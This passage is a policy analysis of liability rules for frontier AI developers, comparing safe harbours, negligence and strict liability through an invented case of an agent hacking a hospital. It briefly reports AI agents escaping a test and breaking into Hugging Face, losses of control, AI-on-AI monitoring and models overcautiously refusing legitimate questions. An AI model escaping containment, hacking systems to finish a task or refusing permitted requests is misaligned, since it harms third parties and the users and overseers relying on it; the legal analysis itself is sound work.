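Under ordinary liability, a developer's lawyers may advise it to write less about the dangers of its models, even if regulators and other developers would find the information useful, because a protocol that lists a danger helps plaintiffs prove that the developer foresaw it. A safe harbour changes that advice, because the developer loses its protection if it doesn't disclose the dangers. The effect would be greatest on developers that no statute requires to publish a protocol, since California already requires the largest developers to publish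 one.

A developer that sells one model throughout the country would rather write one safety protocol than a different one for each state. Illinois's SB 3444 would treat a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's substantially similar framework, so a protocol written for California could probably serve in Illinois. The act would also stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. OpenAI seems to be referring to these provisions when it talks about harmonisation. They would reduce paperwork more than legal risk, because courts in other states would not have to accept the Illinois defence when their own law applied.

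Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply. Someone who uses the telephone network to defraud thousands of people is liable to them, but the telephone company is not. A power company may have to pay when its badly maintained lines start a fire, but nobody sues it when a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. Ball expects most other software and economic activity to depend on AI in the same way. If he is right, making AI developers pay for every misuse would come close to making them pay for society's harms in general.

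Negligence law normally limits liability to harms the defendant could reasonably foresee. Ball doubts that this rule would limit liability much for AI, because intelligence plays a part in everything people do and almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and sells the water. If the seller were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in that business for long.

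Ball adds that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that uses models from Alibaba and Anthropic and that the Chinese startup Monica marketed mainly to Western users. If a company deployed Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest defendant to sue, however small its part in the harm. Developers that publish their models' weights have a further problem, because they can't monitor users and anyone can remove the safeguards. A plaintiff can always argue that a closed model would have been safer, so for open models Ball expects negligence to work like strict liability.

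Ball acknowledges that his comparison with utilities is limited, because many of the industries with this protection are also among the most heavily regulated in America. He thinks statutes and regulation deal with the misuse of their services better than lawsuits do, but SB 3444 would add no comparable regulation.

More importantly, Ball's argument covers only what users do. He accepts that if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, its developer "could and likely should" be liable. He wrote that before OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. His reasoning supports the part of SB 3444 on weapons, where a human criminal uses the model. It gives much less support to the part on models acting on their own, where, as in the hospital case, there is no criminal user to blame.

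**Hindsight.** Defenders of safe harbours can also point out that jurors always judge a developer after the disaster. Suppose the $20 million precaution would have lowered the yearly chance of the hospital attack by only 0.3 percentage points. It would have prevented $15 million a year in expected losses, so a careful developer could reasonably have skipped it. But jurors who know that the attack happened may feel that it was always likely. If they put the reduction at 0.6 points instead of 0.3, the precaution seems worth $30 million a year and the developer seems careless.

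A developer can use documents it wrote before anyone was hurt to show whether it published a protocol and followed it, which leaves less room for hindsight bias. A jury would still have to judge recklessness after the event, but the bias would need to be much stronger to make a reasonable decision look reckless than to make it look negligent.

### The RISE Act: a professional stands in between

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. The federal bill, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, would also grant immunity from civil suits in return for disclosure, but only where professionals such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers use the AI product to serve their clients.

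The developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification. VentureBeat describes the model card as covering training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations. The specification contains the system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behaviour. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) adds that the developer must release both before deployment and keep them up to date. The developer could remove trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing.

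The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* reports that the bill excludes self-driving vehicles and developers that act recklessly or commit misconduct. Lummis's office denied that the bill would create "blanket immunity", saying that developers would have to disclose enough for professionals to choose their tools sensibly and that professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

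Drug law has long worked in a similar way. In most states a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn about a prescription drug by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risk. If a doctor relies carelessly on an AI product that the RISE Act covers, the patient can still sue the doctor, who usually carries insurance. Someone injured by a chemical weapon has no such professional to sue, and the terrorist who built it is unlikely to be insured. This argument for the RISE Act therefore doesn't carry over easily to SB 3444.

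Congress has shown little interest in the bill. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction.

### Ball's plan: outsiders check the developer

Ball would require developers to be certified against safety standards, not merely to publish documents, before they received immunity. A government commission would license private organisations to set the standards and certify developers. Joining the scheme would be voluntary. A certified developer would undergo an audit about once a year and, in return, would face no tort liability when other people misused its models. It would remain liable as usual for everything else, including harm done by a model it was running internally.

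The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is usually easier to prove than recklessness, so victims would have a somewhat better chance of winning in court than under SB 3444. The private certifier could also withdraw protection from a developer that broke its rules.

Developers could all choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's licence, which would remove the protection of every company that the certifier had approved. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since it could lose its own safe harbour after another client's disaster. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument. It might be too blunt to use, because it would punish companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball also admits that certifiers would need staff from the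 AI industry, some of whom would have a financial interest in the companies they audit. He suggests requiring these staff to sell such holdings or limiting their number.

Ball treats very large harms in almost the opposite way to SB 3444, which protects developers only above its threshold. He prefers full protection from claims over misuse, but would let lawmakers limit it to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage or fewer than a set number of deaths. For larger incidents, a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the protection could end altogether. Ball warns that fewer developers might join if the protection were weaker, and a voluntary scheme does nothing about those that stay out.

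### SB 813: how California removed the protection

Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored a California bill built on similar ideas. The version Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 contains no safe harbour.

The digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how legislators weakened the bill's protection for developers. In the first version to address AI, California's Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify models. A developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its model was certified when the plaintiff was injured (an affirmative defence). Legislators then replaced this defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. In May 2025 a committee held that version back, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

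The presumption would have changed the law less than the defence would have. Plaintiffs in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, and under the presumption they could still have won by proving it, though they would also have had to overcome an official certificate.

In 2026 the bill came back without the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a plan for a state commission that would write auditing standards. AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it. The legislature later dropped the commission too.

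SB 813, which Newsom signed, gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but their fees can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one.

Only two of the law's provisions deal with liability. Under the first, failing to comply with a standard under the law does not by itself make anyone liable. Under the second, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury can therefore consider the audit and still find the developer careless, as in ordinary tort law.

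The table applies each rule to the hospital patients' negligence claim, assuming the developer has published every document, passed every audit and obtained every certificate the rule requires.

| Rule | What happens to the patients' claim |
|---|---|
| SB 3444 | It fails unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |
| RISE Act | It goes ahead, unless a professional was using the agent in work for a client |
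| Ball's plan | It goes ahead, because the user did not misuse the model |
| SB 813, first AI version | It fails |
| SB 813, 2025 amendment | It succeeds only if the patients overcome the presumption of reasonable care |
| SB 813, as signed | It goes ahead, and the jury can take the audit into account |

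## The case for liability based on fault

The final version of SB 813 lets a jury decide whether an audited developer took reasonable care. Supporters of fault-based liability want the same test to apply after a catastrophe, so that a developer would pay only if its carelessness caused the harm. Some are content with existing negligence law, while others want a statute that spells out the duty of care.

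### Why carelessness should decide

The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored California's SB 53, opposed SB 3444. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED that there was no reason to reduce AI companies' liability. Carmakers, hospitals and chemical plants are already liable for carelessness, so on this view developers must justify being treated differently. The size of the possible harm is a poor reason for different treatment, because the law normally expects more care from people who do more dangerous things.

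Fault-based liability also partly addresses Ball's worry about unpredictable exposure. If the court judges its conduct accurately, a developer that took every precaution worth taking owes nothing, however large the loss. SB 3444 would instead protect developers that published a plan and followed it, including some that may have been careless.

The negligence standard also changes with the technology. The jury asks what a careful developer would have done with the methods available at the time, so it can consider a recently invented safeguard without any new law. A legislature that writes a list of required tests, by contrast, has to keep amending it.

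Victims can sue a company for negligence without proving that anyone meant harm, by arguing that the company should have foreseen the danger and guarded against it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that most hacking laws assume a person who intended to break in, but a company may not know what its agent is doing.

The communication scholar Martin Hilbert likewise looks for human choices behind a model's behaviour. He divides them into five layers, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the care taken after release. A developer that can't predict a model's every output may still know the kinds of failure to expect, and Hilbert thinks it remains responsible for those. In the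 hospital case, the developer needed to foresee only that an agent might break into someone's computers to finish a task, not which hospital it would attack.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts warn American law may not cover rogue agents. That doubt is the main reason for writing the duty into a statute.

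### Judge Hand's formula

The cost-benefit test in *Carroll Towing* comes from an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges, and one barge broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save it.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He said that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L), and the burden of taking the precaution (B). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

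B < P × L.

Hand's formula treats the precaution as if it removed the whole risk. Most precautions only reduce it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the *fall* in expected loss:

B < (P before − P after) × L.

The hospital precaution would reduce expected harm by (1% − 0.4%) × $5 billion, or $30 million a year. That is more than its $20 million cost, so leaving it out is negligent.

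The result depends heavily on how much the precaution cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate precisely. The precaution is worth its cost only if the cut exceeds 0.4 percentage points. One expert might estimate 0.2 points and another 1 point, and the jury would have little past experience to check them against. This uncertainty matters less for cheap precautions. A safeguard costing $2 million a year needs to cut the chance by only 0.04 points, so experts who disagree widely about the risk could still agree that a careful developer would have paid for it.

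Juries don't usually see the formula. A judge normally tells them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, its current summary of this area of law, lists much the same factors as the formula: the likelihood of the harm, its potential severity, and the burden of the precaution. The formula mainly helps to organise an argument that lawyers will make with documents and witnesses.

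It also shows why negligence liability can deter a developer that thinks it would probably win in court. If the developer skips the precaution, it risks claims averaging up to $50 million a year. If it takes the precaution, it spends $20 million and owes nothing, even for an attack the precaution failed to stop, as long as the court judges its conduct accurately. So taking the precaution saves the developer money whenever it expects victims to win more than 40% of the time. That threshold is higher where the law excludes some of the loss.

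### From carelessness to recklessness

Some laws protect defendants unless their conduct was worse than ordinary negligence, and then the victims have more to prove.

**Gross negligence** has no single American definition. According to the *Restatement*, the term read literally means especially bad negligence. California's courts look for a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. New York's highest court has described it as conduct close to intentional wrongdoing, which makes it hard to distinguish from recklessness. A plaintiff who could prove gross negligence in California might therefore fail in New York on the same evidence.

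Under the *Restatement*, a defendant is reckless only if they knew of the risk, or knew facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position. The burden of the precaution must also have been so slight, compared with the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference to the risk. An older definition, in the *Restatement (Second)*, puts more weight on the degree of danger, which must be substantially greater than ordinary negligence requires.

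The table applies the current definition to three versions of the hospital case. The last two change the invented facts.

| What the developer knew | Yearly cost of the precaution | Expected loss avoided each year | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents sometimes break into systems | $20 million | $30 million | Negligent |
| Agents sometimes break into systems | $500,000 | $30 million | Negligent, perhaps grossly; reckless if the jury finds that the risk to hospitals was obvious |
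| Its own tests put the yearly chance of this attack at 20%, falling to 8% with the precaution | $20 million | $600 million | Probably reckless |

In the last version, the patients can use the test results to prove that the developer knew of the risk and to argue that $20 million was small compared with it. But they must obtain those results and connect them to the people who made the decision. If an engineer saw the results but the executives who approved the release did not, the developer will argue that the company never knowingly took the risk.

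A recklessness rule can also discourage testing, because a worrying result is evidence against the developer, who could otherwise say that it didn't know of the danger. Ordinary negligence removes much of this incentive, because a developer can be liable for not running tests that a careful developer would have run. This is a good reason to prefer negligence to SB 3444's recklessness limit, though under the bill a developer would at least have to run the tests promised in its protocol to keep its immunity.

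### What if every developer skips the same precaution?

Hand dealt with this problem in an earlier shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard radio warnings of the storm and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner said that tug companies did not generally supply receivers.

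Hand accepted that industry custom is often a good guide to reasonable care. But he held that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A suitable radio was reliable and cost little compared with a barge and its cargo, so the tugs should have had one. Under the *Restatement*, following custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive.

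*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. Its example is the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the federal standards agency. No law requires private developers to follow the framework, but if a developer ignored it, a plaintiff can show the jury that the developer disregarded widely accepted advice. If the developer did follow it, the plaintiff can still argue that the advice was inadequate.

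Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following industry custom is not a complete defence. This matters for frontier AI because few companies build the models, and they write much of the guidance themselves. Several of them founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes recommended practices. Without this rule, developers could protect themselves from lawsuits by all adopting the same weak practice.

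Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to watch them closely, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The developer in the hospital case could say that it used the same kind of monitor as everyone else. The patients could answer that the developer could have afforded to cut the agent off from outside networks until a person approved a connection, even if no competitor did so.

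Hand had an easier case in *The T.J. Hooper* because anyone could buy a radio. If no laboratory has tried a safeguard, the hospital victims will struggle to show that it works or what it would cost, and most of the people qualified to testify may work for the companies that chose not to build it. *The T.J. Hooper* is therefore most useful where developers take different precautions and one of them has already shown that a better one is possible. Developers might also ask courts to treat them like doctors, whose accepted practice defines reasonable care in most malpractice cases. But the public has had much longer to judge the results of medical practice, and patients usually agree to treatment, whereas the hospital victims never agreed to the use of the agent.

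### SB 1047's duty of reasonable care

California's SB 1047 was the most developed attempt to write a fault-based standard into a law on frontier models. Early versions required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which critics could read as close to a guarantee. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to rely less on enforcement before harm occurs and more on liability afterwards. The next month legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and restricted civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

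The bill as passed required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to be one that, if carried out, would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

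SB 1047 also directed courts judging reasonable care to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison with competitors followed *The T.J. Hooper*, so a developer could argue in its defence that it had matched the industry, but might still lose.

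Only the Attorney General could have sued under these provisions. He could have sought damages, court orders and, for a first violation that caused harm, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The hospital patients would have kept their ordinary negligence claims but gained no new right to sue.

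Governor Newsom's main objection when he vetoed SB 1047 was that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The veto is therefore weak evidence on whether reasonable care is the right standard. SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, imposes no general duty of reasonable care. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

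### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced a bill aimed at hacking by AI agents. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and the fault it requires depends on the defendant.

The news site MeriTalk reports that a *developer* would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. After the Hugging Face intrusion, any frontier developer would have trouble denying that it had reason to know. The dispute would then be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is nearly the same question as in an ordinary negligence case. On the invented numbers, the developer in the hospital case would probably lose.

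An *operator*, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss. The wording is awkward because the law doesn't recognise an agent as having a state of mind. Hawley's explanation is easier to apply. MeriTalk reported the day before the announcement that he wanted users to be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, the bill would probably not make the user in the hospital case liable, because they gave the agent an ordinary task.

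Hawley used the same word about developers, saying that they should answer for designing agents "in a reckless fashion". The rule MeriTalk describes is stricter than a recklessness standard. It covers developers who had *reason to know* of a danger, even if they didn't actually know of it, and it can hold them liable for omitting a safeguard that was worth its cost but not cheap. If the developer's part of the bill required recklessness, the patients would probably lose on the original facts.

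The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offences. Victims' right to sue is less clear. The existing hacking law lets people sue if they suffer at least $5,000 in loss, as Dickinson Wright notes, and it covers physical injury. But the same provision forbids claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Unless Congress changed that sentence, a developer would argue it bars the claim the patients want to bring.

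The bill's criminal penalties raise a separate problem, because criminal law usually requires proof of a state of mind. Murphy said that the bill would make the heads of AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports that speakers at a congressional panel on October 13 warned against assuming criminal intent merely because an agent did something unlawful. Prison is also a severe penalty for a developer that only misjudged which safeguards were reasonable. A legislature could avoid this by requiring proof of negligence for damages and recklessness for crimes.

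The bill also covers only hacking. Someone injured by a chemical weapon built with a model's help would still depend on state negligence law.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, also describes its aim as helping injured people sue for damages.

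Trahan's draft therefore focuses on people whose position under the Hawley-Murphy bill is unclear. The hospital patients are third parties because they never used the agent. A law could make it easier for them to sue by confirming that developers owe strangers a duty of care, by making the developer prove that it was careful, or by removing the need to prove fault. The draft's stated aim is consistent with all three, but only the first two would be fault-based.

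Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Trump America AI Act*, a discussion draft from March 2026, would let victims bring negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). Victims would then have little reason to choose negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, unless the evidence of carelessness was strong enough to help with the jury.

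Her draft would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. This matters to companies that run agents. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can't take away a stranger's claim against the provider, but if it also requires the customer to reimburse the provider, the careless party may not be the one that finally pays.

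### Can a court tell whether a developer was careful?

Ball doubts that judges and juries have the expertise for AI cases, but they already decide cases about aircraft, drugs and chemical plants, with expert witnesses on both sides. Federal judges can exclude experts whose methods are unreliable. They can also appoint neutral ones, although they seldom do. The question in a negligence case is also narrower than whether a model is safe. The account of OpenAI's July incident at the October panel included three possible failures: poor isolation of the training environment, weak monitoring, and a slow response after discovery. A jury can understand any of these. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a different training method would have made the agents behave better, so Ball's objection is stronger for claims of that kind.

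A more practical difficulty is that the laboratory holds most of the evidence. A plaintiff can demand documents and question employees under oath, but in federal court the complaint must first contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and victims may not have them. According to the California attorney general's complaint, OpenAI had not made public most of the losses of control that it disclosed to him. Painter asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents, which would help victims at this stage.

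Courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs who could not know what went wrong. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. A judge might likewise require an explanation from a developer that holds all the records, or a legislature could presume carelessness when a developer fails to keep records.

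Good records can also help protect a careful developer from liability. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises companies to keep test results and monitoring logs, because in California they can no longer defend themselves by blaming the AI's autonomy. Kierans and colleagues argue more generally that documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. They draw partly on research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that records of good governance could help nuclear operators. The nuclear industry, however, has had decades of inspections to establish what good records look like.

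Opponents of negligence liability say that frontier AI developers can't follow a standard that nobody has written down. But negligence law has covered new technology without a written standard before. Drivers owed reasonable care before traffic codes existed, and courts clarified the rules as they decided cases. Frontier AI catastrophes should be rare, however, and many lawsuits settle, so courts may decide too few cases to show developers what reasonable care requires. A statute with a list of factors like SB 1047's would give developers some guidance before the first verdict. It would still leave hard cases, such as an open model that several people modified before it caused harm.

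Even a perfectly informed court would leave some victims unpaid. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. In the hospital case, a developer that takes reasonable care by buying the $20 million precaution still leaves a 0.4% yearly chance of the attack, an expected loss of $20 million a year. A further precaution that cost $15 million and halved that chance would reduce the expected loss by only $10 million, so a careful developer could decline it. If the attack then happened, 140 people would be seriously injured and the developer would owe them nothing.

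## The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer in the hospital case would have to compensate the 140 patients even if it had taken every precaution worth its cost. Supporters think this is fairer to people who never agreed to the risk. They also expect developers to think harder about whether to release a model if they must pay for all the harm it does. American courts already apply strict liability to a few dangerous activities, so the patients could ask a judge to extend it to frontier AI without waiting for a new law.

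### Reservoirs, dynamite and frontier models

The rule comes from an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but failed to seal them properly, and the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. It reasoned that someone who puts land to an unusual use by bringing a dangerous thing onto it must pay if the thing escapes and does harm.

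American courts developed this idea into a rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, also called ultrahazardous ones. Blasting is the usual example. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* explains that a crew can take every care and still not control where all the debris lands. The company therefore pays for the damage even if it took precautions. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, puts frontier AI development in the same category. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Fortune that fault typically doesn't matter when companies do highly dangerous things, so she thought SB 3444 set "the bar very low" (Munis reports).

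The *Restatement (Second)* lists six factors for judges to weigh. The table applies them to training and releasing a frontier model.

| Factor | How it applies |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Unclear. A 0.4% yearly chance of the hospital attack is low, but the *Restatement* accepts a low chance if the possible harm is vast, as with a nuclear explosion |
| Likelihood that any harm will be great | Supports strict liability for weapons and attacks on critical systems, but not for everyday errors |
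| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Supports strict liability if careful developers still can't make their models reliable |
| Not in common usage | Unclear. Few companies train frontier models, but a great many people use them |
| Unsuitable location | Barely applies, since a model can do harm wherever it has a connection |
| Dangers outweigh value to the community | Probably counts against strict liability for most models |

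The case for strict liability depends heavily on what reasonable care can achieve. Gabriel Weil told Rhode Island legislators that leading experts expect powerful future systems to require major technical breakthroughs before they are safe to deploy (*Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, 2025). A developer could answer that a particular accident had an ordinary, preventable cause. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful handling and maintenance could have prevented it. A judge who thought that better isolation would have stopped the hospital agent could reason the same way. The patients would reply that even the $20 million precaution stops only six in ten such attacks.

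The newer *Restatement (Third)* makes strict liability harder to argue for. It limits strict liability to activities that pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and Ramakrishnan points out that it excludes any activity in common usage. Its commentary counts electricity supply as common usage, even if only one company runs the wires, because the wires reach almost every building. A developer with millions of users could similarly argue that its AI is in common usage. Ramakrishnan expects the case for calling AI development abnormally dangerous to weaken further as more companies build models with dangerous abilities.

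Courts have also generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from someone's improper use of the product. This helps a developer less if customers use its model over the internet, because the developer controls the computers that run the model and can cut customers off. A developer that has published its model's weights has no such control, so it is more like a gun seller.

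A judge could therefore reasonably decline to treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan accepts that a legislature could end the dispute by declaring it so, but he thinks that would be a mistake.

### Whether to release the model at all

Weil's main argument is that negligence suits seldom examine the decision to engage in a risky activity in the first place. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, he told the Rhode Island legislators, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether the developer left out some established safety technique. He thinks they are unlikely to ask whether anyone should have released such a model given how little is known about making it safe.

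Economists distinguish between the level of *care* (how safely someone does something) and the level of *activity* (whether, how much and how fast they do it). Suppose releasing the model in the hospital case is worth $35 million a year to the developer, before it pays for safety or harm. The $20 million precaution still leaves $20 million a year of expected harm. The table shows what a careful developer would do, assuming courts judge care accurately.

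| $ million a year | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the release to the developer | 35 | 35 |
| Cost of the precaution | −20 | −20 |
| Expected damages after the precaution | 0 | −20 |
| Developer's gain or loss | 15 | −5 |
| Decision | Release | Don't release |

If $35 million is the whole benefit to society, the release costs $40 million and leaves people $5 million a year worse off. Strict liability gives the efficient result, which is that the developer doesn't release the model. Under negligence the developer releases it anyway, because the patients and hospitals bear the remaining $20 million.

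The technology trade group TechNet opposed a strict liability bill in Rhode Island, arguing partly that it would remove the incentive to invest in safety (*HB 8052*, 2026). On these figures, though, the incentive would remain. A strictly liable developer that released the model without the precaution would expect to pay $50 million a year in damages, so the precaution would save it $10 million after its cost. The objection is stronger when the developer couldn't pay the damages.

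Strict liability can also affect when a developer releases a model. Suppose the developer could delay the release to test an untried way of containing agents, at a cost equivalent to $3 million a year, and doing so would halve the remaining chance of an attack to 0.2%. Its total expected cost would fall to $33 million, and the release would become profitable. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that negligence gives developers little reason to look for such methods, since it requires only well-established ones. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

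Weil restated the argument about activity levels in a July 2026 manuscript. Ramakrishnan, who quotes it, thinks it underestimates negligence law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to take. The usual jury instruction on reasonable care doesn't separate care from activity either. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

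He is probably right about an obviously dangerous release. But in the hospital case, costs exceed benefits by only $5 million a year, and a jury could hardly detect so small a gap by estimating the whole model's value. Strict liability leaves that estimate to the developer, which knows more about its model and has a reason to get it right.

Ramakrishnan also says that negligence suits expose how companies make decisions, because plaintiffs have to search for evidence of carelessness. Strict liability gives plaintiffs less reason to search, but it also gives developers less reason to avoid tests that might produce worrying results, because compensation claims would no longer depend on what the developer knew.

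### When other people share the benefits

The $35 million counts only the developer's gain. If the release also brings other people $10 million a year in benefits that the developer can't charge them for, the total benefit is $45 million and society is $5 million a year better off. The developer would still lose $5 million under strict liability, so it would hold back a model worth releasing, but it would release the model under negligence.

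Ramakrishnan's chief objection to strict liability is that a model people use for almost everything probably does a lot of good that its developer never earns money from. He also worries that models would refuse legitimate requests. For example, if a developer had to pay whenever someone used its model's answer about drug doses to harm themselves, it might train the model to avoid the subject, even though most people who ask have good reasons.

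Weil would address outside benefits with subsidies such as grants, tax credits and prizes. In the hospital example, a $10 million subsidy would make the release profitable again. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the developer handles a particular question about medicine. To change that, the government would have to reward specific answers in specific circumstances, and he doubts any legislature will set up such a scheme soon.

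Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument for everyday uses. His objection has less force against a law that covers only catastrophes, because a developer would face little risk of liability for a single answer about doses. On the hospital figures, the choice between the two rules changes the developer's decision only if releasing the model is worth between $20 million and $40 million a year to it. Above that range, the developer releases the model under either rule, and strict liability mainly determines who bears the loss.

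Strict liability might not make the developer pay for all the harm, either. Suppose again that $1.5 billion of the hospital loss is purely financial and that courts still exclude it. If the developer took the precaution, its expected damages would be $14 million a year and its total cost $34 million. It would release a model worth $35 million to it, even though the full cost to society was $40 million. A legislature that adopts strict liability for Weil's reasons therefore also has to decide which losses developers must pay for.

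### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model state bill that covers only catastrophes. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges wouldn't have to weigh the *Restatement* factors. A developer would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused, and could not defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

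The bill applies only if the harm includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The 140 hospital patients fall well short of 500, but the $3 billion in property damage is enough for the bill to cover the attack. SB 3444 would weaken victims' claims once the harm passed its threshold, whereas the ARCH Act would strengthen them.

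Unlike California's SB 53, the ARCH Act adds up deaths and injuries over 12 months across all of one developer's models. If a company's chatbots caused 100 separate suicides in a year, the bill could apply. Ramakrishnan's worry about overcautious answers would then partly apply too. The first families to sue also might not know whether they had a strict liability claim until others had died.

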